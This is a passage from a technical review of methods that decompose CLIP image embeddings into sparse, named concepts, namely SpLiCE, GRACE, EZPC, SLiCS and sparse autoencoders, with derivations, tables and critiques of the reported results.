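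where gᵢ is the text encoder's output for word i. Applying the same kind of centring to MSCOCO's images and captions brings the average cosine to zero among images, among captions and between the two.

The second rescaling is important because the l1 penalty is the same for each unit of weight on every atom. If some atoms were longer, the solver could rebuild the same embedding with smaller weights on them, so the penalty would favour them just because of their length. However, the embeddings of vague words that lie near the vocabulary's average are short after the subtraction, so rescaling stretches them the most.

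Subtracting the image mean also changes what the weights mean. Suppose an image embedding is a constant offset plus the sum of ωᵢdᵢ over all concepts. The image mean is then the same offset plus the sum of ω̄ᵢdᵢ, where ω̄ᵢ is the average amount of concept i in MSCOCO, and the difference is

$$z_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{img}}=(\omega_1-\bar\omega_1)d_1+\dots+(\omega_k-\bar\omega_k)d_k$$

Centring removes the offset, but each weight then measures how much more of a concept the image contains than an average MSCOCO photograph does. Concepts with less than the average amount would need negative weights, which SpLiCE doesn't allow, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the centred problem. This matters little if the averages ω̄ᵢ are tiny, as they will be for most of the 15,000 concepts, but it would matter for a concept that is in most photographs.

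Bhalla and colleagues checked for this by decomposing the image mean. SpLiCE decomposed it into "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" with uncentred words, and into "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" with centred words. They conclude that the mean contains little beyond the fact that the input is an image. The words fit that conclusion, but they don't report how closely these few words reconstruct the mean. "Closeup" and "posed" also apply to only some photographs, so centring may make SpLiCE slightly less likely to include them in a decomposition.

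"Flickr" could be specific to this dataset, because MSCOCO's photographs come from that website. A collection of paintings or X-rays would have a different mean. Subtracting MSCOCO's mean would leave the difference between the two means in every embedding, where it would probably appear as the same few words in every description. A user who only wants to know how the images in such a collection differ from each other could subtract the collection's own mean instead.

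When Bhalla and colleagues left out centring, zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction on CIFAR100 got worse, and SpLiCE's concepts matched human captions on MSCOCO less closely.

### Solving for the weights

SpLiCE minimises ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ over non-negative weights w. The original goal was a high cosine similarity between Cw and z, which depends only on the direction of Cw. Optimising cosine similarity directly would require dividing by the length of Cw, which would make the problem non-convex, so Bhalla and colleagues drop the division and rescale after solving.

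Most of the SpLiCE experiments used a ready-made solver from scikit-learn, a standard Python library. To process many images at once on a graphics card, the researchers wrote their own version of ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits a problem into two easier ones and makes their solutions agree. One copy of the weights, w, handles the reconstruction error, and a second copy, v, handles the penalty and the sign constraint. A third vector, u, accumulates the difference between w and v, and a number ρ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

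For the first copy, the method minimises

$$\|Cw-z\|^2+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-v+u\|^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives 2Cᵀ(Cw − z) + ρ(w − v + u) = 0, and solving for w gives the first update:

$$w\leftarrow(2C^\top C+\rho I)^{-1}\left(2C^\top z+\rho(v-u)\right)$$

For the second copy, it minimises 2λ times the sum of v plus the same disagreement term, with v ≥ 0. The slope for each entry is 2λ − ρ(w + u − v), so

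$$v\leftarrow\max\left(w+u-\frac{2\lambda}{\rho},\;0\right)$$

The last update adds the remaining disagreement to the running total:

$$u\leftarrow u+w-v$$

Bhalla and colleagues print equations that differ from these in two places. Their first update has 2Cw where the derivation gives 2Cᵀz. The 2Cw term can't be right, because it has 512 entries and the other terms have 15,000. It would also leave the image out of the calculation. Their second update subtracts λ/ρ instead of 2λ/ρ.

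We can see the effect of the missing factor of two with a single atom that is perpendicular to all the others and whose dot product with the image is a. Once the updates have settled, w equals v, and if the weight is positive, the second update requires u = 2λ/ρ. Substituting this into the first update gives w = a − λ, the exact solution found earlier for the l1 penalty. With the printed threshold, u is λ/ρ and the weight is a − λ/2. Someone who implements the printed version would therefore apply half the intended penalty and get longer descriptions. This error could go unnoticed, whereas the first slip is probably only a misprint because it would stop a program from running.

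The matrix in the first update is 15,000 by 15,000, but it doesn't depend on the image, so a program needs to invert it only once. A standard identity reduces this to inverting a 512 by 512 matrix. Bhalla and colleagues set ρ to 5 and stop when the two copies differ by less than 0.0001 and v has almost stopped changing. A batch of 1,024 images takes fewer than 1,000 rounds, and the results are about the same as scikit-learn's.

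### Getting back to a CLIP embedding

To use the reconstruction in place of the original, SpLiCE adds the image mean back and rescales to length one. This puts the reconstruction back among the image embeddings, so the modality gap is removed only while the solver runs. Restoring the gap is probably wise, because Liang and colleagues found that changing its size affects zero-shot accuracy and that widening it sometimes helps. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* also cites two studies that tried to narrow the gap after training and reported possible losses on downstream tasks.

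Bhalla and colleagues describe SpLiCE as rescaling Cw to length one before adding the image mean, but their formula adds the mean to Cw directly. The difference matters because Cw is short. In the example of the foal on the beach, the seven largest weights add up to 0.32. With at most 20 concepts, all the weights together come to about 0.45, and Cw can't be longer than that. The image mean has a length of about √0.3 ≈ 0.55, so under the formula it would outweigh the words, and the reconstructions of very different pictures would be close together. In the original embedding, the part that remains after subtracting the mean has a length of about √0.7 ≈ 0.84. Rescaling Cw to length one first comes much closer to that.

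The mean also inflates some measurements. A description with every weight at zero would return only the mean, which has an average cosine similarity of about 0.55 with MSCOCO images.

### Where a sum of words breaks down

The dictionary has no entry longer than two words, so it lacks names such as "American Staffordshire terrier". SpLiCE can sometimes describe a breed by its visible features instead. It describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, which are black with poodle-like fur, using "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Its description of Dalmatians includes "dog breed", "spots" and "spotted". This works when common words can express what distinguishes a breed, but two similar species of duck may differ only in details that rarely appear in captions. A user who knows which names matter can add them to the dictionary, as Bhalla and colleagues did with ImageNet's class names.

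A sum also doesn't show which words belong together. One of Bhalla and colleagues' examples has the caption "Adult with orange umbrella walks on bricked open area." SpLiCE gives "red umbrella" a weight of 0.07 and "orange background" 0.01, so "orange" describes the background instead of the umbrella. The decomposition also includes both "woman walks" and "businessman" at 0.03. Another photograph shows a knife stabbing an orange that has a sad face. Its decomposition includes "oranges", "depression" and "unhappy", but doesn't connect the sadness to the orange, and the knife is missing from the top seven.

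This is partly due to CLIP itself. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on scenes with two objects. For each scene, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" against "blue square and orange triangle". It chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

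The image embedding still contains information about which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear probe for each object to predict its attribute, then tested the probes on unseen combinations of object and attribute. On images, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for guessing. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vectors of the individual concepts from the image embeddings and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for recognising the concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for recognising whole objects. Most of the information that links a colour to its object therefore lies outside the sum of concepts.

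SpLiCE can't recover this information by adding phrases such as "blue triangle" to its dictionary unless CLIP's text encoder represents them in a way that matches the image embeddings. The image enters SpLiCE's objective only through Cᵀz, the list of its cosine similarities with the atoms, so two images with the same similarities get the same description even if their embeddings differ. Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's matching of images and text by training a linear transformation of the text embeddings on captions with swapped attributes. The same transformation might help SpLiCE's phrases, but SpLiCE would then need training.

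Written text in a picture causes a different kind of error. For a picture captioned "A statue of a cow sitting under a sign on grass.", the largest weight is 0.06 for "wedding sign", and "cow", "shop logo" and "sweets" each have a weight of 0.04. Bhalla and colleagues explain that SpLiCE has picked up the text on the sign, and infer that CLIP prioritizes text over objects. One picture in which "cow" and "sweets" have equal weights is weak evidence for that inference, but it does show that a reader can't tell from the list whether a photograph contains sweets or only a word for them. Similarly, "benefit" is the fifth most common concept for ImageNet's class of face powders because it is a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the images.

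SpLiCE's lists consist mostly of nouns. Bhalla and colleagues labelled the active concepts by part of speech on several datasets, and found that verbs and adjectives appear much less often and with much smaller weights. They take this as a sign that both CLIP and the decompositions centre on objects. They also suggest that a noun can convey an adjective's meaning, as "lemon" includes both "yellow" and "fruit". The l1 penalty encourages this, because one weight on "lemon" adds less to the penalty than separate weights on the other two. The vocabulary may also explain part of the pattern, since the common words in captions are probably mostly nouns.

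## Trained mappings onto a fixed vocabulary

SpLiCE solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. The alternative is to train one mapping in advance that turns any embedding into concept weights with a few matrix multiplications. This is faster and, unlike per-image optimisation, the training can use relationships between images.

The time a trained mapping saves over SpLiCE depends on whether images are processed singly or in bulk. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) timed SpLiCE and their trained mapping, EZPC, on an Nvidia H100. Classifying one image took 5.8 milliseconds with CLIP alone, 5.9 with EZPC and 339 with SpLiCE. When the embeddings were already stored, SpLiCE took only 4.5 milliseconds per image, probably because it could solve for many at once. At that rate, a million images take 75 minutes, compared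 with under a second for EZPC.

EZPC uses a simple trained mapping that multiplies the image embedding by a matrix with one column per concept. Each column starts out as the text embedding of a phrase such as "has feathers". EZPC maps the class names in the same way, then computes each class score as the dot product of the image's concept scores and the class's concept scores. The vocabulary has thousands of phrases, but nothing makes the concept scores sparse or non-negative. If a concept has negative scores for both the image and a class, it raises that class's score even though it fits neither.

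Training balances keeping the columns near their phrases against reproducing CLIP's predictions. When Ozdemir and colleagues held the columns very close to their phrases, EZPC correctly classified 37% of images from unseen ImageNet classes, compared with 69% at their usual setting and 71% for CLIP. When they let the columns move freely, accuracy matched CLIP's but unrelated concepts appeared among the strongest, so a trained atom can drift from its name without lowering accuracy.

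A trained mapping also can't achieve a lower sum of error and penalty than SpLiCE's solver, which already finds the weights that minimize it. Peirone and colleagues object that solving for each image separately misses how concepts combine across images. This motivates their own trained mapping, GRACE, whose objective compares whole batches of images. They also object that solving separately may encourage shortcut learning, but this doesn't fit SpLiCE well, since SpLiCE learns nothing from images except their mean.

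### From cosines to weights in GRACE

GRACE starts from the cosine similarity between the embedding z and each concept's text embedding. Peirone and colleagues note that synonyms in the vocabulary can make these values uniformly positive, so that far too many concepts seem to be present. A small neural network therefore takes z as input and produces a gate h between 0 and 1 for every concept. The full calculation is

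$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_j &= \cos(z,c_j)\\
\tilde\alpha_j &= \alpha_j\,h_j(z)\\
w_j &= \frac{\exp(\tilde\alpha_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\tilde\alpha_k/\tau)}\\
\tilde z &= w_1Qc_1+w_2Qc_2+\dots+w_KQc_K
\end{aligned}$$

The third line is the softmax function, with the temperature τ fixed at 0.05. Q is a trained matrix that moves the text atoms towards the image embeddings. CLIP's encoders stay frozen, so training adjusts only Q and the gate network.

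Suppose a word that fits the picture has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it and an unrelated word has 0.2. Without the gate, the fitting word gets e² ≈ 7 times the weight of the unrelated one. In a vocabulary of 2,139 concepts, ten fitting words would share 3% of the total weight. If the gate closes completely on the unrelated words, the ratio becomes e⁶ ≈ 403 and the ten words share 65%.

The gate can also change how words rank. A word with a cosine of 0.2 and an open gate has a weight of 0.2, so it ranks above a word with a cosine of 0.3 and a half-closed gate, which has a weight of 0.15. The weights therefore depend on the gate network's training as well as on CLIP's cosine similarities.

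Peirone and colleagues checked whether the gate reduces redundancy by sorting a vocabulary of 15,000 web-caption concepts into 120 clusters of related words. The 25 strongest concepts for an ImageNet class came from a median of 16 clusters with the gate, compared with 9 without it.

### What "sparse" means here

Softmax gives every concept a weight above zero, because exponentials are always positive, and makes the weights add up to one. For every image, the l0 count is therefore the size of the vocabulary and the l1 norm is 1, so an l1 penalty would have no effect. Softmax weights can be "sparse" only in the sense that a few concepts hold most of the weight.

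GRACE encourages this with a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one. For each image, it adds the following term to the training loss:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(w_k+\epsilon)$$

The setting ω lies between 0 and 1, and lower values favour more concentrated weights. The tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when a weight is zero. With two concepts, equal weights of 0.5 give a sum of logarithms of −1.4, while weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give −4.6. Training minimises the loss, so it pushes the weights towards the uneven pair.

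Peirone and colleagues measure how concentrated the weights are by adding up the k largest. With the 2,139-concept vocabulary, the 50 largest weights make up 73% of the total. The other 27% is spread over more than 2,000 words, at about 0.0001 each. Each of these words is negligible alone, but together they contribute to the reconstruction, so a list of the top ten words omits part of what GRACE adds up.

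A larger vocabulary lowers the fitting words' share. In the example with ten fitting words and closed gates for the rest, their share falls from 65% to 18% if the vocabulary grows to 18,490 concepts, the size Peirone and colleagues use for images. The share would rise with more fitting words, higher cosines for those words, or negative cosines for the unrelated ones.

### A rotation in place of a shift

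SpLiCE addresses the modality gap by subtracting two means. GRACE instead rotates the text atoms with an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves the similarity between atoms such as "horse" and "mare".

In the previous section's simplified model of the gap, the best positive sum of correct words had a cosine of 0.51 with an image of four concepts and 0.36 with an image of ten. If Q mapped the direction shared by all texts to the one shared by all images and left the concept directions unchanged, an equally weighted sum would reach a cosine of 0.94 for four concepts and 0.86 for ten.

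Nothing forces Q to leave those directions alone, though. It preserves how the words relate to each other, but not how each word relates to the images. Peirone and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, using a 700-concept vocabulary. They measured how often the reconstruction led to the same answer as the original embedding in a video retrieval test, and how well the weights agreed with people's judgments of which videos are similar:

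| Map applied to the text atoms | Same answer as the original | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 53.9 |
| Orthogonal (GRACE) | 77.9% | 51.0 |
| Any linear map | 79.9% | 48.3 |
| Small neural network | 80.4% | 47.9 |

Letting the atoms move more freely improves reconstruction but reduces agreement with people, the same trade-off as in EZPC. The orthogonal map is a reasonable compromise, but someone who only wants to read the weights might be better off with no map.

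### Training on pairs of images

GRACE doesn't minimise the distance between an embedding and its reconstruction. Its main loss has two parts, which it computes over a batch of embeddings that all have length one:

$$\sum_i-\log\frac{\exp(\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}\;+\;\sum_{i,j}\left(\tilde z_i\cdot\tilde z_j-z_i\cdot z_j\right)^2$$

The first part has the same form as CLIP's loss, with reconstructions in place of captions. It requires each reconstruction to be closer to its own image than to other images, but not necessarily close. Cosine similarities of 0.5 with its own image and 0.2 with the rest would give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.6.

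The second part of the loss, which Peirone and colleagues call isometry, makes two reconstructions as similar to each other as the original embeddings were. If the embeddings of two kitchen photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their reconstructions should too. Rotating all the reconstructions together wouldn't change this part of the loss, so GRACE needs the first part to set their orientation.

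A further term uses category labels: the class for ImageNet photographs, and the general activity, such as cooking, for videos. It adds up

$$\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}\,D(w_i\,\|\,w_j)$$

where δ is 1 for two inputs of the same category and −1 otherwise. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical weights and largest for weights that don't overlap. Training therefore makes weights more alike within a category and less alike between categories.

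For ImageNet, the second effect probably dominates. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 classes, only about 130 of the 130,816 pairs share a class. The term therefore mostly rewards GRACE for describing different classes with different words, even for classes such as husky and malamute that should have nearly the same description.

### How many words GRACE needs

Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on 3.8 million first-person video clips, using embeddings from the Perception Encoder, a newer CLIP-type model. The full vocabulary contains 2,139 verbs and nouns, the most frequent quarter of those in the clips' captions.

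To find out how many of these words are redundant, they computed the singular values of the word-embedding matrix, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each main axis. They counted the axes needed to account for 90% or 50% of the total squared singular values, and kept that many words. They chose the words greedily, each time adding the one that the words already chosen reproduced least well. They also tried a taxonomy that merges related words, so that "mop" and "scrub" both become "clean", and a list that GPT-5.4 wrote.

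| Vocabulary | Concepts | Agreement with people | Weight on the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frequent words | 2,139 | 56.3 | 73% |
| Pruned to 90% | 343 | 51.4 | 99% |
| Pruned to 50% | 79 | 42.1 | 100% |
| Merged taxonomy | 700 | 51.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4's list | 414 | 52.3 | – |

Cutting the vocabulary from 2,139 words to 343 loses 4.9 points, and cutting it to 79 loses 14.2, so Peirone and colleagues are generous in concluding that a few well-chosen concepts retain most of the quality. The last column doesn't support that conclusion either, because it measures how concentrated the weights are, not how good the reconstruction is. With 79 concepts, the top 50 would hold 63% of the weight even if all the weights were equal.

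The largest vocabulary did best, but the choice of words matters as well as their number, since GPT-5.4's 414 words did slightly better than the taxonomy's 700. The two pruned lists have fewer concepts than a typical embedding has dimensions, so their worse results are also some evidence for overcomplete vocabularies.

### Agreement with people about videos

The agreement scores come from ConVisBench, a set of 610 video pairs. People rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity of main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. The score is the Spearman correlation between a method's ranking of the pairs and people's ranking, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five aspects.

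Peirone and colleagues measured the similarity between two videos in two ways. They compared each video's embedding, or its reconstruction, with the other video's caption, and they compared the two videos' concept weights directly.

| Method | Embedding against captions | Weights against weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, undecomposed | 51.7 | – |
| SpLiCE | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| GRACE | 41.5 | 56.3 |

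GRACE's weights match human judgments better than SpLiCE's or the undecomposed encoder does. Peirone and colleagues infer that the concepts keep the meaningful information and filter out noise. However, GRACE's score of 56.3 comes from comparing videos with videos, while the encoder's 51.7 comes from comparing videos with captions. On the caption test, GRACE scores ten points below the encoder. Peirone and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses the plain cosine similarity between the encoder's two video embeddings, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from the concepts or from leaving out the captions.

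GRACE's lead over SpLiCE is better evidence. GRACE scored higher on four of the five aspects, while SpLiCE scored higher on objects, at 62.1 against 58.6. The vocabulary may also matter, because GRACE with 700 concepts scores 51.0, almost the same as SpLiCE.

GRACE scores 51.6 even on the order of actions, though its weights describe a whole clip and contain no information about order. People presumably rate broadly similar videos as similar in most respects, so the test shows that the weights capture overall similarity, not that each named concept is right.

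### Taking the evidence from captions

EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025), gets its concepts from the captioning model BLIP-2 instead of from CLIP. BLIP-2 writes ten captions for each ImageNet photograph, and each concept's score is its relative frequency in those captions. The scores are never negative, and they are sparse because a word that appears in no caption scores exactly zero. The vocabulary of 18,490 words is overcomplete. EXPLAIN-R then learns a linear combination of these concepts that stands in for the embedding and reproduces CLIP's similarities between images and texts. In a user study, people rated its explanations as more relevant, complete and useful than a baseline's.

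Generating the captions takes a lot of compute. It took about 3,000 GPU hours when Peirone and colleagues adapted EXPLAIN-R to their video clips. A more basic problem is that BLIP-2 might mention a dog that CLIP's embedding barely represents, and the explanation would then describe the photograph rather than the embedding.

Peirone and colleagues tested this by replacing the caption evidence with a list of the concepts that best match the embedding by cosine similarity. The stand-in then agreed with the original encoder's predictions more often on all seven datasets, rising from 50% to 68% on ImageNet. But it got worse at matching photographs with their captions, ranking the right caption first for 35% of MSCOCO images, down from 44%. Captions seem to help with tasks that involve captions, but they are a poorer guide to the encoder's predictions than the concept list.

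### Several atoms for one concept

All these methods give each concept a single direction. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, give each one a group of atoms:

$$z\approx B_1a_1+B_2a_2+\dots+B_Sa_S,\qquad a_j\ge 0$$

The columns of Bⱼ are the atoms for concept j, and aⱼ lists their weights. Each concept has its own small cone, so the "animal" part of an embedding can point in different directions for a dog and a horse. A user can search with only the "animal" part of a dog image's embedding to find similar dogs, whatever the background.

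SLiCS takes image embeddings and a list of the concepts in each image, labelled by people or by zero-shot classification. It learns a group of atoms for each concept by alternating between two steps. First it finds the best non-negative weights for each image, fixing the weights at zero for the groups of absent concepts. Then, for each atom in turn, it subtracts the other atoms' contributions from the image embeddings that use it and fits the atom to what remains. Because the atoms are learned from image embeddings, the modality gap doesn't affect the fit. After learning the atoms, SLiCS describes each group with the words whose embeddings its atoms can best approximate.

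SLiCS trains only the dictionary, so it still has to solve for the weights of each new image. The weights are non-negative and sparse, with whole groups set to zero. The dictionary need not be overcomplete, since 80 concepts with five atoms each make only 400 atoms.

Li and colleagues justify positive weights by arguing that opposite directions may represent negation or dissimilar images. Dissimilarity is the better reason, because CLIP's embeddings of antonyms are far from opposite.

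They also found that searches work better when SLiCS fits only one concept's atoms to the embedding. The "animal" part then keeps more of the original embedding, but some of what it keeps may belong to other concepts, such as the grass or the sky.

### Picking concepts one at a time

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) builds a vocabulary for a particular classification task. Its method, PCBM-ReD, first uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the embeddings of the training images. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each direction most, proposes concepts and scores them from 1 to 10. In an example about bird species, "white bellies" gets 8, while "aquatic environment" gets only 3 because relying on the background would be a shortcut. A greedy algorithm then keeps the concepts that best reconstruct the images and rejects any that is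 a linear combination of those already chosen.

That rule means the dictionary can't be overcomplete, but in return no two sets of weights give the same sum.

To find an image's weights, PCBM-ReD uses a sparse coding algorithm such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the concept that best matches the part of the embedding not yet accounted for, then refits the weights of all the concepts chosen so far. The weights are sparse but can be negative. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings reconstructed from these weights averaged 87.0% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for one trained on the original embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89%, compared with 72.90% for CLIP. Results this close suggest that each reconstruction uses many concepts, perhaps more than a person would want to read.

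*From Weights to Concepts* uses a non-negative version of the same pursuit algorithm to describe axes of the matrices inside CLIP's attention heads, the parts of the image encoder that move information between patches. Its method, SITH, needs no images or training. The vocabulary comes from ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday concepts. The method meets all three constraints: each axis has a fixed number of concepts, the weights are positive, and the vocabulary is overcomplete.

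SITH's addition is a preference for concepts that belong together. If r is the part of the axis still to be explained and S is the set of concepts chosen so far, each new candidate c gets the score

$$r\cdot c+\lambda\times\text{the average of } c\cdot c_j \text{ over } c_j \text{ in } S$$

With λ = 0.3 and five concepts, one axis maps to "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Together, these phrases make it clear that the axis is about pairs, though no single phrase gives that meaning.

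*From Weights to Concepts* compares this with simpler methods, using a language model to rate how well the words in each list fit together. Taking the best-matching words gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, while ordinary non-negative pursuit gave good reconstructions but incoherent lists. SITH's version fell between the two. The ratings somewhat favour SITH's version because its score also rewards coherence.

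The preference for words similar to those already chosen suits an axis with one meaning better than a photograph of several things. Suppose the pursuit has already chosen "red" for a photograph of a red apple. "Apple" matches the remainder at 0.30 and has a similarity of 0.2 with "red", while "scarlet" matches at 0.20 and has a similarity of 0.7. With similarity weighted by λ = 0.3, "scarlet" scores 0.41 and "apple" 0.36, so the pursuit adds a second word for the colour before one for the fruit.

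## Sparse autoencoders, which learn the concept vectors

A sparse autoencoder learns its atoms from the embeddings instead of taking them from a word list, so the atoms start out unnamed. Automatic naming has so far produced reliable names for only a small share of them.

### From embedding to weights and back

A sparse autoencoder is a network with two layers. The encoder turns an embedding z into K weights, and the decoder turns the weights back into an embedding:

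$$w=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(E(z-b)+e\right),\qquad \hat z=Cw+b$$

E is a matrix with one row per feature, e holds one offset per feature, and b is a vector that the network subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The columns of C are the atoms, so the decoder computes the same weighted sum as the other methods.

The wide middle layer makes the dictionary overcomplete. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used 8, 16 and 32 times as many features as dimensions. The ReLU makes the weights non-negative. Sparsity needs something extra, because nothing in the formula stops thousands of features from being active at once. The simplest addition is an l1 penalty in the training loss:

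$$\|z-\hat z\|^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

This objective is nearly the same as SpLiCE's. But SpLiCE keeps the atoms fixed and searches for one image's weights, whereas training an autoencoder adjusts the atoms, the encoder and the offsets over a large collection of embeddings. Training needs no labels. Afterwards, computing a new image's weights takes only one pass through the encoder.

If the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, that single pass can find the best weights exactly. SpLiCE's solution in this case was max(a − λ, 0), where a is an atom's dot product with the embedding. The encoder computes the same thing if its rows equal the atoms and every offset is −λ. When atoms overlap, an exact solver has to adjust the weights repeatedly, because a large weight on "horse" reduces the weight needed on "mare". One layer can't do this, but the rows of E don't have to equal the columns of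 C, so training can make the "mare" row respond negatively to the part of the embedding that "horse" already accounts for. This gives a fast approximation to the solver's answer.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also keep every atom at length one because, as in SpLiCE, longer atoms would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

### TopK, BatchTopK and dead features

TopK avoids the shrinkage that the l1 penalty causes, but it can stop some features from learning. A feature outside the top k for an image contributes nothing to that image's reconstruction, so training on the image doesn't change it. A feature that isn't in the top k for any image never improves, and researchers call it dead.

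Wider dictionaries have a larger share of dead features. With k = 64, Zaigrajew and colleagues counted 335 dead features out of 6,144, then 2,079 out of 12,288 and 9,347 out of 24,576. Quadrupling the width gave only 2.6 times as many live features. Their autoencoders with an l1 penalty had no dead features at any of these widths.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each image. Suppose one photograph produces the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another produces 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK with k = 2 keeps two values from each. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, so the first photograph gets three features and the second gets one.

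This would make an image's description depend on the other images in its batch. After training, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* avoids this by replacing the batch rule with a fixed threshold for each feature. The threshold is the feature's smallest positive value in a batch, averaged over several batches. The average number of active features then stays close to the target.

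The Kempner Institute compared BatchTopK with other methods on 600,000 MSCOCO embeddings from each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. One of these methods was JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. At the same sparsity, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all reconstructed the embeddings better than semi-NMF, an older factorisation method with non-negative weights. BatchTopK did slightly better than the other two, and both TopK variants were easier to train than JumpReLU.

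### Matryoshka autoencoders

Choosing k in advance means choosing one level of detail for every use. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid this by training at many levels at once, in a design named after Russian nesting dolls. The encoder runs once per image. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the 64 largest weights, again from the 128 largest, and so on up to all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

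$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|z-\hat z_i\|^2$$

Here ẑᵢ is the reconstruction from the kᵢ largest weights. A feature among the top 64 contributes to every reconstruction, while the 3,000th contributes only to those that use the most weights. Training therefore encourages larger weights for features that explain most of the image and smaller weights for finer details.

The coefficients αᵢ determine how much each level counts. Uniform weighting sets them all to 1. Reverse weighting decreases them from 7 at the sparsest level to 1 at the densest, which favours short descriptions.

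The last level allows every feature to be active, and the loss doesn't penalize the number or size of the weights. An extra feature with a tiny weight therefore lowers the loss if it makes the reconstruction even slightly better. This matters because Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the TopK step after training and keep only the ReLU.

They describe the result as about 80% sparse, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original embedding. The sparsity figure is the share of features that are zero, so an image can still have many active features. Their main results are for CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 768 dimensions, and autoencoders with 6,144 features. For the reverse-weighted version, 82.9% of the weights are zero on ImageNet, which leaves about 1,050 active features per image, more than the 768 numbers in the original embedding.

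The table shows the other results, converted in the same way. The last column gives the number of features that passed all the naming tests described below.

| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance unexplained | Dead features | Reliably named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | 490 | 18.5% | 0 | 97 |
| l1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 2,160 | 0.4% | 0 | 29 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 310 | 17.2% | 335 | 238 |
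| TopK, k = 256 | 610 | 1.1% | 296 | 134 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 1,050 | 0.7% | 4 | 140 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 1,550 | 0.2% | 22 | 125 |

The TopK rows confirm that the step was off during evaluation. With k = 64, the step would leave at most 64 features active, but the reported sparsity of 95.0% implies about 310.

Reconstructing an embedding well from 1,050 features isn't much of an achievement. By Carathéodory's theorem, any vector in a concept cone is a non-negative sum of at most d atoms, where d is the number of dimensions. Here d is 768, so 768 atoms are enough whenever this dictionary can rebuild an embedding exactly, but the encoder cannot search for that shorter sum.

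Widening the autoencoder from 6,144 to 24,576 features increases the number of active features from about 1,050 to 1,790. The active share falls from 17.1% to 7.3% only because the total grows faster, though Zaigrajew and colleagues count this fall as an improvement.

The comparison with TopK is also closer than they suggest. The k = 256 TopK model uses about 40% fewer active features than the reverse-weighted Matryoshka model and leaves only slightly more variance unexplained. The Matryoshka design has a clearer advantage on captions, which none of these autoencoders saw in training. There, the k = 256 model leaves 37% of the variance unexplained, and the reverse-weighted Matryoshka model leaves 6%. This is useful for anyone who wants one autoencoder for images and text, though a thousand active features can reconstruct much of an embedding without matching the right concepts.

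Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend training on captions instead, because they find that text-trained models transfer better to images than the reverse. Their uniform-weighting results support this, since the text-trained model leaves 1.5% of the variance of images unexplained, while the image-trained one leaves 2.6% of the variance of text. Their reverse-weighting results are less useful because all four scores for the text-trained model are identical on images and text, down to the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

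### Twenty features instead of a thousand

The Matryoshka model in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* comes much closer to a readable description. It also has 6,144 features, but it uses about 20 per image and explains 76.0% of the variance, compared with 99.3% for the 1,050 features above. The two experiments used different versions of ViT-L/14 and different training images, but that can't account for a fiftyfold difference in the number of features used per image. Most of the extra features explain very little each. Even in a narrower dictionary of 768 features, one active feature explained 31% of the variance, ten explained 61% and fifty explained 75%.

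The two papers also use the name "Matryoshka" for different designs. Zaigrajew and colleagues nest each image's largest weights, so a feature can be in the top 64 for one image and not for another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* nests the dictionary. It splits the features into fixed groups and requires the first group to reconstruct every embedding alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. The early features therefore have to be useful for many images, so they should represent broad concepts. BatchTopK limits the number of active features.

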